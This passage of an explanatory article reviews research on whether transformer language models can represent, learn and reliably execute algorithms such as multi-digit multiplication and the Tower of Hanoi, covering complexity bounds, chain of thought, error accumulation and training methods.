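# Can transformer models reliably execute algorithms like multi-digit multiplication and Tower of Hanoi?

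## What it means for a transformer to execute an algorithm

A transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that current models usually split numbers into tokens of at most three digits, so 4042 becomes at least two tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information to each position from earlier ones, and a small sub-network then transforms each position separately. The final layer yields one new token, which the model appends to the text before running the whole stack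 again to get the next.

Because a model reads its own output, it can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A scratchpad is a chain of thought in a fixed format that records each step of a procedure, usually one that the model learned in training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Standard fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model further on questions and final answers only.

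Multi-digit multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle both have short, well-known procedures, yet language models have often failed at them when the numbers have more digits or the puzzle has more disks. What these failures mean depends on which of three questions one asks. The first, representation, is whether any setting of the network's weights computes the algorithm. The second, learning, is whether training finds such a setting, ideally one that also solves instances longer than any in the training data, which is called length generalization. The third, reliable execution, is whether the trained model gets every step right, perhaps for a thousand steps in a row.

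A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. It scored under 1% after standard fine-tuning and 100% after training with implicit chain of thought, a method that gradually removes the written steps until the model computes them internally. Weights that perform the multiplication therefore exist for this architecture, but standard fine-tuning did not produce them.

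Execution also differs from planning, which is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Solving the Tower of Hanoi from its rules alone requires planning, but someone who already knows the procedure only has to execute it. Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by giving the model external tools, such as a calculator or a code interpreter, or by using decomposition, which splits a long task into short steps and gives each to a separate model call. The dispute is mostly about what the model does without such help.

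### The two procedures

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4, and 86 has b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 8. Column k of the product collects every digit product whose positions add up to k, and r stands for the carry:

sₖ = the sum of aᵢ·bⱼ over all i + j = k

digit cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

carry rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) divided by 10, rounded down

The carry into column 0 is zero. For 47 × 86 the columns come out as follows.

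| Column k | Digit products | sₖ | With carry | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7·6 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7·8 + 4·6 | 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4·8 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 4,042. The leading 4 is entirely a carry, which depends on every column to its right. In general, the digit in column k depends on all the products with i + j ≤ k. Two n-digit factors produce n² digit products, and the middle column, which is the fullest, holds n of them. A model that writes numbers in the usual order has to produce the leading digit before it has written any of the columns that determine it. This is why Bai and colleagues, like several groups before them, wrote the digits in reverse.

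The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, numbered 0 to 2, and n disks of different sizes, numbered from 1 for the smallest. The disks start stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. The player moves one disk at a time, takes only the top disk of a stack, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is recursive: move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, then move the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 with T(0) = 0, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, the fewest moves possible. Three disks, for example, take seven moves.

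| Move | Disk | From → to | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 → 2 | 3, 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 → 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 → 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 0 → 2 | – | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 | – | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 → 2 | – | – | 3, 2, 1 |

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple paper at the centre of the later dispute, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models the rules and this list as an example. They checked whether each move was legal and whether the final position solved the puzzle, but did not require the shortest solution.

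The Tower of Hanoi can also be solved without recursion. Every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cyclic order, and every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Each move therefore takes little calculation. The difficulty is the length of the answer, which must list every move, 1,023 of them for ten disks. Multiplication has a much shorter answer, since the product of two n-digit numbers has at most 2n digits, but the intermediate steps needed to compute it don't appear in the output unless the model writes them down.

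### What a single pass can compute

Theorists use circuits to study what transformers can represent. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain that circuits suit this purpose because a transformer does a great deal in parallel within each layer, but has the same number of layers however long the input is. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The larger class TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible.

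Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided its internal numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. Each layer translates into a few layers of gates, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far higher than is practical.

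Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the theorem is asymptotic. It concerns inputs that grow without bound, so a real model may well solve small instances of a problem outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, though most theorists believe it is. Any claim that a transformer can't solve some polynomial-time problem in a single pass at this precision therefore depends on that conjecture.

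The TC⁰ bound does not rule out multiplication, because multiplying two integers is itself a TC⁰ problem. A threshold circuit can compute all n² digit products at once, then add up the results in a fixed number of further layers, without passing carries from column to column. The bound therefore does not explain why language models multiply badly.

Numerical precision is a better candidate. Feng and colleagues studied transformers that write a product token by token. They proved that with logarithmic precision, a constant number of layers and a width of order n² are enough to multiply n-digit numbers. With a constant number of bits per value, every network of a given depth and polynomially bounded width fails once the numbers are long enough. This is because constant precision limits the network to AC⁰, a class of circuits that cannot compute majority, and a network that could multiply could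 also compute majority. Adding two numbers remains feasible even at low precision. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, lower precision likewise hurt multiplication but had little effect on simple addition.

Researchers disagree about which of the two theorems describes real hardware. Feng and colleagues count 32-bit arithmetic as logarithmic precision, since 32 is a plausible scale for contexts of a hundred thousand tokens, and count 8-bit and 4-bit formats as constant precision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, treat both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic as constant, which would mean that a transformer can't multiply arbitrarily long numbers in a single pass. But real chips and real multiplication problems have fixed sizes, so neither theorem settles whether a particular model can multiply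 two ten-digit numbers.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) obtained a stricter result under a stronger simplifying assumption, that each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Under this assumption, computing the middle bit of an N-bit product requires a chain of thought whose length is at least proportional to N. The schoolbook method takes about N² steps, but the team also used the Fourier transform to construct a chain of order N log N. Real attention blends many positions, so the lower bound does not directly apply to it.

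### What written steps add

After a transformer writes a token, it takes that token as input to its next pass, so writing T tokens means running its layers T times in sequence. Each pass builds on the results of earlier ones, so the depth of a single pass no longer limits the whole computation.

Li and colleagues showed how to build, for any circuit with T gates, a transformer that evaluates the circuit in T written steps, even at constant precision. Each token it writes is the value of one gate. The encoding of the token's position stores what kind of gate comes next and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, and the rest of the layer combines them. They also trained small transformers to compose long sequences of rearrangements of five objects, a task that theorists believe is outside TC⁰. The models solved it with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy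 was mostly near 20%, the level expected from guessing.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. With polynomially many tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. A chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input length is enough to simulate any finite-state machine. The proof assumes a modified architecture, with attention that averages equally over the top-scoring positions, a mask that hides the current position, and a slightly generalized normalization step. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer result showing that transformers with softmax attention, the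 kind used in practice, can simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved a limit that applies to every transformer, however it was trained. If the chain of thought is replaced with filler tokens or a restatement of the question, accuracy is at most the best that a shallow circuit can achieve on the task. When they erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The limit does not constrain multiplication in principle, since a shallow (TC⁰) circuit can multiply perfectly.

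The Tower of Hanoi also poses no theoretical obstacle apart from length. The number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks, but each move takes little work, and a model that lists the moves gets at least one new forward pass for each. Twenty disks would take 1,048,575 moves, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can hold at once.

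### From possible to reliable

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) considers the case where suitable weights exist and training has come close to them. For each task, it compares the trained model to an idealized transformer that is right on every input. By the expressivity theorems, such a transformer exists, given enough precision and enough written tokens. In this account, the trained model behaves like the ideal one with slightly wrong parameters. The deviation is usually too small to change the output, but occasionally it crosses a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token, which can be enough to ruin the answer in an exact procedure.

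The simplest estimate of the damage assumes that steps fail independently. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes s steps without error with probability pˢ. The per-step error rate is 1 − p. For the Tower of Hanoi, where s = 2ⁿ − 1, the formula gives these chances of a flawless run:

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
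| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would thus fail at ten disks more often than not. To succeed in 99 runs out of 100, it would need a per-step error rate of about one in 100,000. Errors accumulate more slowly in scratchpad multiplication, because the work grows with the square of the number of digits instead of exponentially. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers involves 400 digit products. Ignoring the additions, a model that gets each product right 99.9% of the time would get all of them right about 67% of the time.

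Independence is a strong assumption, because some steps are harder than others, a mistake can make the next one more likely, and a reasoning model may catch an error and go back. Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula fits real models badly. It is still useful for reading graphs of "collapse", the term researchers use when accuracy falls to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain size, because it shows that this can happen without the model getting worse at single moves. In the 99.9% column, accuracy falls from 77% at eight disks to 2% at twelve.

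## 2023–2024: multiplication failures and the case for pattern matching

A model whose accuracy falls as problems get larger may be running the right procedure with occasional errors, or it may not be running the procedure at all. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that transformers solve multi-step problems largely by matching them to fragments seen in training. They added that when a problem needs unfamiliar combinations of steps, early errors make all the later steps wrong. Much of the later dispute is a reply to this paper.

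### Three tasks and their graphs

The team chose three tasks with exact answers. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where and owns what. The third was choosing the numbers from a list that have the largest sum, without choosing two neighbours in the list. For 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. This is a standard exercise in dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems.

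For each task, the team chose one algorithm and represented its run as a computation graph. Each value the algorithm produces is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. The graph for 7 × 49 starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9, passes through 63, 28 and their carries, and ends at 343. The graph's depth is the length of the longest path from an input, which approximates how many steps must happen in sequence. Its width is meant to reflect how many values a solver has to hold at once, though the paper defines it as the most common shortest distance from a node to an input, which is a distance, not a count. A third measure, the number of nodes divided by the depth, reflects the number of values held at once more directly. A scratchpad is the graph written out as text, with each value after the values it depends on.

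Without any worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. For two four-digit numbers the figure was 4%, according to Dziri (2023) in a summary for the Allen Institute for AI. Adding solved examples, without intermediate steps, changed little. GPT-4's accuracy in that setting, in percent, was:

| Longer factor | × 1 digit | × 2 digits | × 3 digits | × 4 digits | × 5 digits |
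|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 100 | 98 | | | |
| 3 digits | 97 | 88 | 56 | | |
| 4 digits | 93 | 76 | 18 | 3 | |
| 5 digits | 95 | 42 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Examples with full scratchpads helped more, raising the three-digit score from 59% to 92%, but accuracy on the largest problems stayed near zero. The team ran these tests between January and May 2023, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

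The fine-tuning experiments have held up better because they test what a model learns from a known set of examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers, covering every pair of factors up to three digits by three or four digits by two, except for a fifth held back for validation and testing. Accuracy was high on unseen problems of the same sizes but dropped sharply on larger ones. Another version of GPT-3, trained on scratchpads for problems up to three digits by two, was nearly perfect within those sizes but failed on problems with wider or deeper computation graphs.

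The team also checked for grokking, the sudden improvement some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. Sixty passes through the questions and answers, which cost $50,000, did not improve results on larger problems, and neither did forty passes through the scratchpads. The way numbers were split into tokens did not seem to fully explain the failures either. The team trained GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, from scratch on 90 million examples with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit factors, even though its training data included factors of up to four digits.

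These experiments show that GPT-3, trained on all the short cases with one training method, did not learn a procedure that carried over to longer ones. They do not show that a transformer cannot represent multiplication, and Dziri and colleagues note that all three tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. They used one scratchpad format per task and acknowledged that other ways of writing out the steps might work better. Small transformers have since learned to multiply under different training methods.

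### The evidence for subgraph matching

The paper describes what the models do instead as "linearized subgraph matching". A model has seen many pieces of computation graphs, written out as text, and reproduces the pieces that fit the new problem without having learned the rule that generates them.

One line of evidence comes from partly correct answers. The team scored how much information certain input digits give about a given output digit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last digits of the two factors fully determine the last digit of the product, so they score 1. The first digits of the factors score about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. A model could therefore get both ends of a product right without doing the long calculation in between, and GPT-4's answers fit this pattern. With two five-digit factors, it almost never got the whole product right, but its last digit was correct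 every time and its first two digits were correct 98% of the time. Its last two digits were both correct 63% of the time.

In a more direct test, the team took each value in the fine-tuned models' scratchpads and counted how often the whole piece of graph leading up to it occurred in the training data. The counts were significantly higher for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong. This correlation could also arise if the model had learned the procedure imperfectly, since it would then make fewer mistakes on the parts it had practised most. The team had no access to GPT-3's internal activations, so it could not see which tokens the model was using.

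On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the scratchpad training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after a scratchpad with at least one error. A correct product that does not follow from the written steps must come from somewhere else, plausibly from memory of similar products. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the model's answers did not depend entirely on the steps it wrote.

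The team also classified the mistakes. A local error is a wrong step from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct step from wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common, so the models mostly got single steps right but failed to combine them. This result is consistent with pattern matching, but it is equally consistent with a model that runs the procedure and makes occasional mistakes, the explanation that Raju and Netrapalli later defended.

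### The argument from growing error

*Faith and Fate* also argues mathematically that long computations must fail. Its first proposition assumes that each of s independent steps is correct with probability p, so the chance of a flawless run is pˢ, which shrinks exponentially as s grows. After an error, a model can reach the right answer only if the wrong parts happen to combine into it, which is rare for tasks like multiplication.

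The second proposition covers steps that feed into one another. Let ε be the per-step error rate, let sₙ be the probability that the value is correct after n steps, and let c be the highest chance that a step starting from a wrong value lands on the right one. The value after step n is correct either because the last value was correct and the step worked, or because the last value was wrong and the step happened to repair it. This gives

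sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)·sₙ₋₁ + c·(1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c)·sₙ₋₁ + c

and for large n the right-hand side settles at c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 0.1% and a repair rate of 0.01%, long computations succeed at most 9% of the time.

The algebra is sound, but the result depends on the two constants. The paper assumes that the repair rate c is much smaller than the error rate ε, which is reasonable if repairs only happen by accident. A model that rereads and corrects its work would have a larger c. With a repair rate of 10% and the same error rate, the ceiling rises to 99%. The propositions also set no minimum for ε, so they can't be used to predict the length at which a given model will fail. As the paper acknowledges, they hold for any solver with a fixed error rate, which would include a person working by hand. They explain why long procedures are hard to execute reliably, but they don't identify a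 weakness specific to transformers.

### Rare versions of familiar tasks

If a model has learned a procedure, it should perform about equally well on common and rare versions of a task that require the same steps. Two studies from 2023 tested this.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that systems trained to predict internet text should do best where such text is plentiful, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. When told which shift to undo and shown an example, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty in counting through the alphabet would not explain why a shift of 2 was harder than a shift of 3. The pattern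 also appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when it had to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on addition in bases other than 10. Adding in base 9 follows the same procedure as ordinary addition, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. On 1,000 two-digit additions, GPT-4 scored 100% in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores were 98.2% and 38.6%. Misunderstanding the notation explains little of the gap, since GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity mattered more than closeness to base 10.

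The same study also contains evidence against simple memorization. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose to 88.4%. Memorized sums alone can't explain that improvement, so the model must have had some general method of adding that the examples helped it apply. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

Reasoning models have narrowed the gap between common and rare versions of a task without closing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the earlier work with o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, the rare version, with 99.9%. GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. The gap returned when the team made the tasks harder, such as by having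 the model sort words that all began with the same letter. Accuracy also still depended on how probable the correct answer was as English text, and ranged from 47% to 92% on shift ciphers. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a related weakness in two small models trained by reinforcement learning. On problems whose rules contradicted familiar ones, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in one model and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the other.

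Unfamiliar number bases remain hard for some recent open models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight reasoning models on addition and multiplication of one- to ten-digit numbers, in base 10 and base 7, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the hardest of the four combinations, the models failed an average of 40% of the problems even by the very lenient standard of one success in 32 attempts. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the unsolved share rose from 6% at three digits to 74% at four. Some of these failures may be due to the cap of 10,240 tokens per attempt rather than to the base.

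### Retrieval or planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar argument about planning. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), his group used a benchmark called PlanBench in 2023 to argue that language models cannot simulate how actions change a situation and rely on approximate retrieval of plans they have seen. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues added that the models lack the internal model of the world needed to produce correct plans on their own, and proposed "LLM-modulo" frameworks, in which a language model suggests plans and outside verifiers check them.

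The standard test is Blocksworld, where a planner rearranges stacks of labelled blocks by moving one top block at a time. It resembles the Tower of Hanoi without the rule about sizes. Models could have memorized solutions to such a familiar problem, so Kambhampati's group also used a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld.

Newer results contradict the general claim that language models can't plan autonomously. Bohnet and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in which GPT-5 matched LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard benchmarks. The frontier models in that evaluation solved Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and produced valid plans of up to 1,194 steps. They also kept much of their ability when objects and actions had meaningless names. Kambhampati's 2024 paper came out months before the first reasoning models, so these results don't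 contradict its findings about the models available then.

In one series of their own tests, Bohnet and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro dig out a growing number of blocks, each buried in a separate tower, and stack them in a given order. The planner LAMA, limited to 60 seconds, began to fail or produce wasteful plans at about 25 blocks. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100. The model still succeeded when the team rewrote the problem as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables, but it began to fail at around 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150.

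Across the whole series, which went up to 220 blocks, Gemini 3 Pro produced a valid plan about 58% of the time and a shortest plan only 21% of the time. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model's successful plans stay on the theoretical optimum. Because each target block has its own tower, a simple routine solves every problem: clear the tower, place the block, and go on to the next. Once a model has recognized this routine, it mostly just has to execute it. Gemini 3 Pro's steady use of about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan is consistent with this. Kambhampati's practical advice still applies, since a planner that fails about four times in ten needs something to catch its failures.

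### Partial methods inside pretrained models

Accuracy scores can't show whether a model is recalling answers or calculating them, so some researchers have studied how models handle numbers internally. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent numbers partly as waves of different frequencies. Slow waves encode roughly how large a number is, and fast waves encode its remainder after division, such as whether it is odd or even. During addition, the model's attention layers mainly compute remainders, while the sub-networks between them mainly estimate the size of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the representation as a helix and found that models add two numbers by combining their helices.

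Bolton and colleagues then looked for traces of such methods in wrong answers. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, up to three digits by four, without letting them write out intermediate steps. Qwen3.5-2B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 56.4% correctly, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times. In 92.7% of those cases, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits meet that condition, so random guessing would do so 44.4% of the time.

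In the column method, the tens digit is (a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + r₀) mod 10, where r₀ is the carry from the units column. Its parity depends on both units digits and on whether each tens digit is odd or even. A model that consistently gets the parity right, even when it gets the digit wrong, has probably done part of the column calculation. The errors in the highest columns were different, with most off by exactly one, as one would expect from a misjudged carry.

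The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in models from Meta and Google. The Meta and Google models were so inaccurate, however, that there may have been little structure to find. The evidence is behavioural, since the team has not yet traced the parity signal inside the network.

Even so, it makes the contrast between heuristics and algorithms less clear. *Faith and Fate* lists the rule for the last digit of a product among the surface patterns, but that rule is exact and is the first step of the schoolbook method. A rough estimate of the product's size is a heuristic. Together, they can determine the exact answer. For 47 × 86, an estimate of 4,050 that is off by less than 50, plus the knowledge that the product ends in 42, leaves 4,042 as the only possible answer. The combination stops working when the numbers grow and the estimate does not become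 more precise. The product of two five-digit numbers has nine or ten digits. GPT-4 in 2023 nearly always got the first two and the last right, which left six or seven in the middle, where the columns have the most digit products to add and no such shortcut applies.

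## 2023–2026: how transformers came to multiply

The column method works the same way for four digits as for forty, so a model that has learned it should be able to multiply longer numbers than those it was trained on. Transformers trained from scratch usually can't, and they have similar trouble with other tasks. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 500. Transformers failed even on some tasks at the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them. One such task was deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times, which takes a single bit of memory.

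Transformers do extrapolate on other tasks, and in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule for telling which ones. They designed RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can easily imitate, and conjectured that a transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Experiments support this rule of thumb, though it is not a theorem, and it helps explain why some number formats work better than others. For example, reversing the digits simplifies the program for addition, because each new digit then depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous one.

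The model also has to find the digits that belong to the same column. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish et al., 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which label each digit with its place in its own number, so that the model can match units with units and tens with tens. Models trained on adding numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit addition.

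Five times the training length is unusual, even for addition. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), a series of papers combined position labels, reversed digits and scratchpads to reach two to three times the training length, with high but not perfect accuracy. The Neural GPU, an older non-transformer network, learned binary arithmetic well enough to handle 2,000 digits, but only from a few random starting points. Even those networks failed on some short, very regular numbers.

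Scratchpads help by splitting a calculation into small steps, but one step that is too large can undo the benefit. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small models wrote out all the partial products, then had to sum as many as nine of them in one step. Two training runs with this format scored 0% on multi-digit products. In a later run, a model computed all six partial products of 983 × 43 correctly but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Recording a running total after each partial product avoids this single large addition.

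### Writing the steps, then removing them

Implicit chain of thought starts from a scratchpad with running totals. Deng, Choi and Shieber developed this version in 2024, and Bai and colleagues used it for their four-digit experiment. For 47 × 86, in ordinary digit order, the scratchpad would read 282 + 3760 (4042), with the running total in brackets, followed by the answer. After each pass through the training data, the procedure deletes eight more tokens from the left of the scratchpad. This removes the first partial product while the model must still write the totals that depend on it, which pushes the model to compute the missing value internally. Eventually only the question and the answer remain.

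The two-layer model reached its perfect score after 13 passes through 80,800 examples. Its counterpart trained only on questions and answers still got only about 1% of answers entirely right after 60 passes, although it got roughly 81% of individual digits right. A 12-layer model did no better. Larger size can still help, though, since Bai and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95%.

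To see what the successful model had learned, the team traced which earlier tokens each attention head drew on. In the first layer, a head typically attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores a blend of their vectors at the current position. This blend identifies the two digits and therefore their product. In the second layer, when the model is about to write a digit of the answer, the heads attend to the positions that hold the products for that column.

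The hundreds digit (column 2), for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry from the columns below. The model reads both factors lowest digit first. It stores the pair a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, and the pairs a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂. The pairs a₁b₀ and a₀b₁, which it uses for the carry, are stored at the position of the answer's units digit. The second layer then collects all of these, forming a shallow tree of lookups with the products at the bottom and the answer digit at the top.

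The team also used a simple linear formula to estimate each column's total, including the carry, from the model's internal state. That total determines both the answer digit and the next carry. The estimates were much more accurate for the successful model than for the one trained on answers alone. The successful model also represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. One direction in the model's internal state therefore separates even digits from odd ones, which fits the parity pattern that Bolton and colleagues found in the wrong answers of a pretrained model.

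### Why the middle digits stay wrong

Under standard fine-tuning, the four-digit model quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. GPT-4's answers in 2023 showed much the same pattern. Those four digits were the only remaining source of error, and training kept adjusting the weights to improve them, without success. Bai and colleagues concluded that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights don't improve even though a very different setting would solve the task.

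They tested this explanation by adding a second training target. Besides predicting the answer, two attention heads in the second layer had to predict the column total through a small linear formula:

total loss = answer loss + λ · (average squared error in the column totals)

Here λ sets the weight of the added target. The two-layer model now reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. Under standard fine-tuning, the model had lacked a signal about the intermediate values.

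This fix requires someone who already knows the algorithm to supply the totals, and it is specific to multiplication, as the team acknowledges. They trained and tested only on four-digit factors, so the result does not show whether the model generalizes to other lengths.

### Does the trouble come from writing numbers in a line?

Bai and colleagues described the obstacle as a long-range dependency, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026) replied in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that this dependency arises from the combination of writing the numbers in one line and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself.

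Wei's alternative places the products of two binary numbers' bits in a grid, with aᵢ·bⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries along. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a network that applies one small rule to every cell repeatedly, on factors of two to six bits. With only 321 parameters, it correctly solved every sampled problem up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 decimal digits, per factor.

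This is far better length generalization than any transformer result above, but it doesn't show that the one-line format causes the failure. Wei gave a small transformer the same grid, and it learned to perform a single step perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero when it had to repeat the step on larger grids. He accepts that the layout and the architecture have to fit each other, and doesn't attribute the failure to either one alone.

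The grid also already contains every partial product, so some of the work is done in advance. Carries still have to cross the whole number, moving one cell at a time over about n + 2 steps for n-bit factors. Wei doesn't count this as long-range dependency because no single step reaches far. But a transformer that answers in one pass can't spread the work over more steps as the numbers grow, so it still faces a long-range dependency. During training, Wei also supplied the correct next state of the grid at every step, much as Bai and colleagues supplied column totals. Both remedies were to teach intermediate values, so the disagreement between the two papers is more about what to call the problem than how to fix it.

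The way numbers are encoded can greatly affect how accurately a transformer multiplies. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 117 million parameters on several number tasks, using numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The model got 29.0% of products exactly right when ordinary tokens split the numbers into groups of digits, and 78.4% with one token per digit. With BitTokens, which pack the 64 bits of a computer's standard number format into a single token, it got 97.8% right without writing any intermediate steps.

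Those scores also depended on a curriculum that began with easy problems. Without it, the BitTokens model's score, which is roughly the share of leading digits it gets right, fell from 99% to 39%. Wei cites a similar result from other work on five-digit factors, where reversing the output, deepening the network, starting with easy problems and balancing the sampling together raised accuracy from 0% to 99.9%. Small transformers can thus learn to multiply numbers of limited length without a written scratchpad, but training on a plain list of questions and answers often isn't enough.

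### How reinforcement learning brings out written steps

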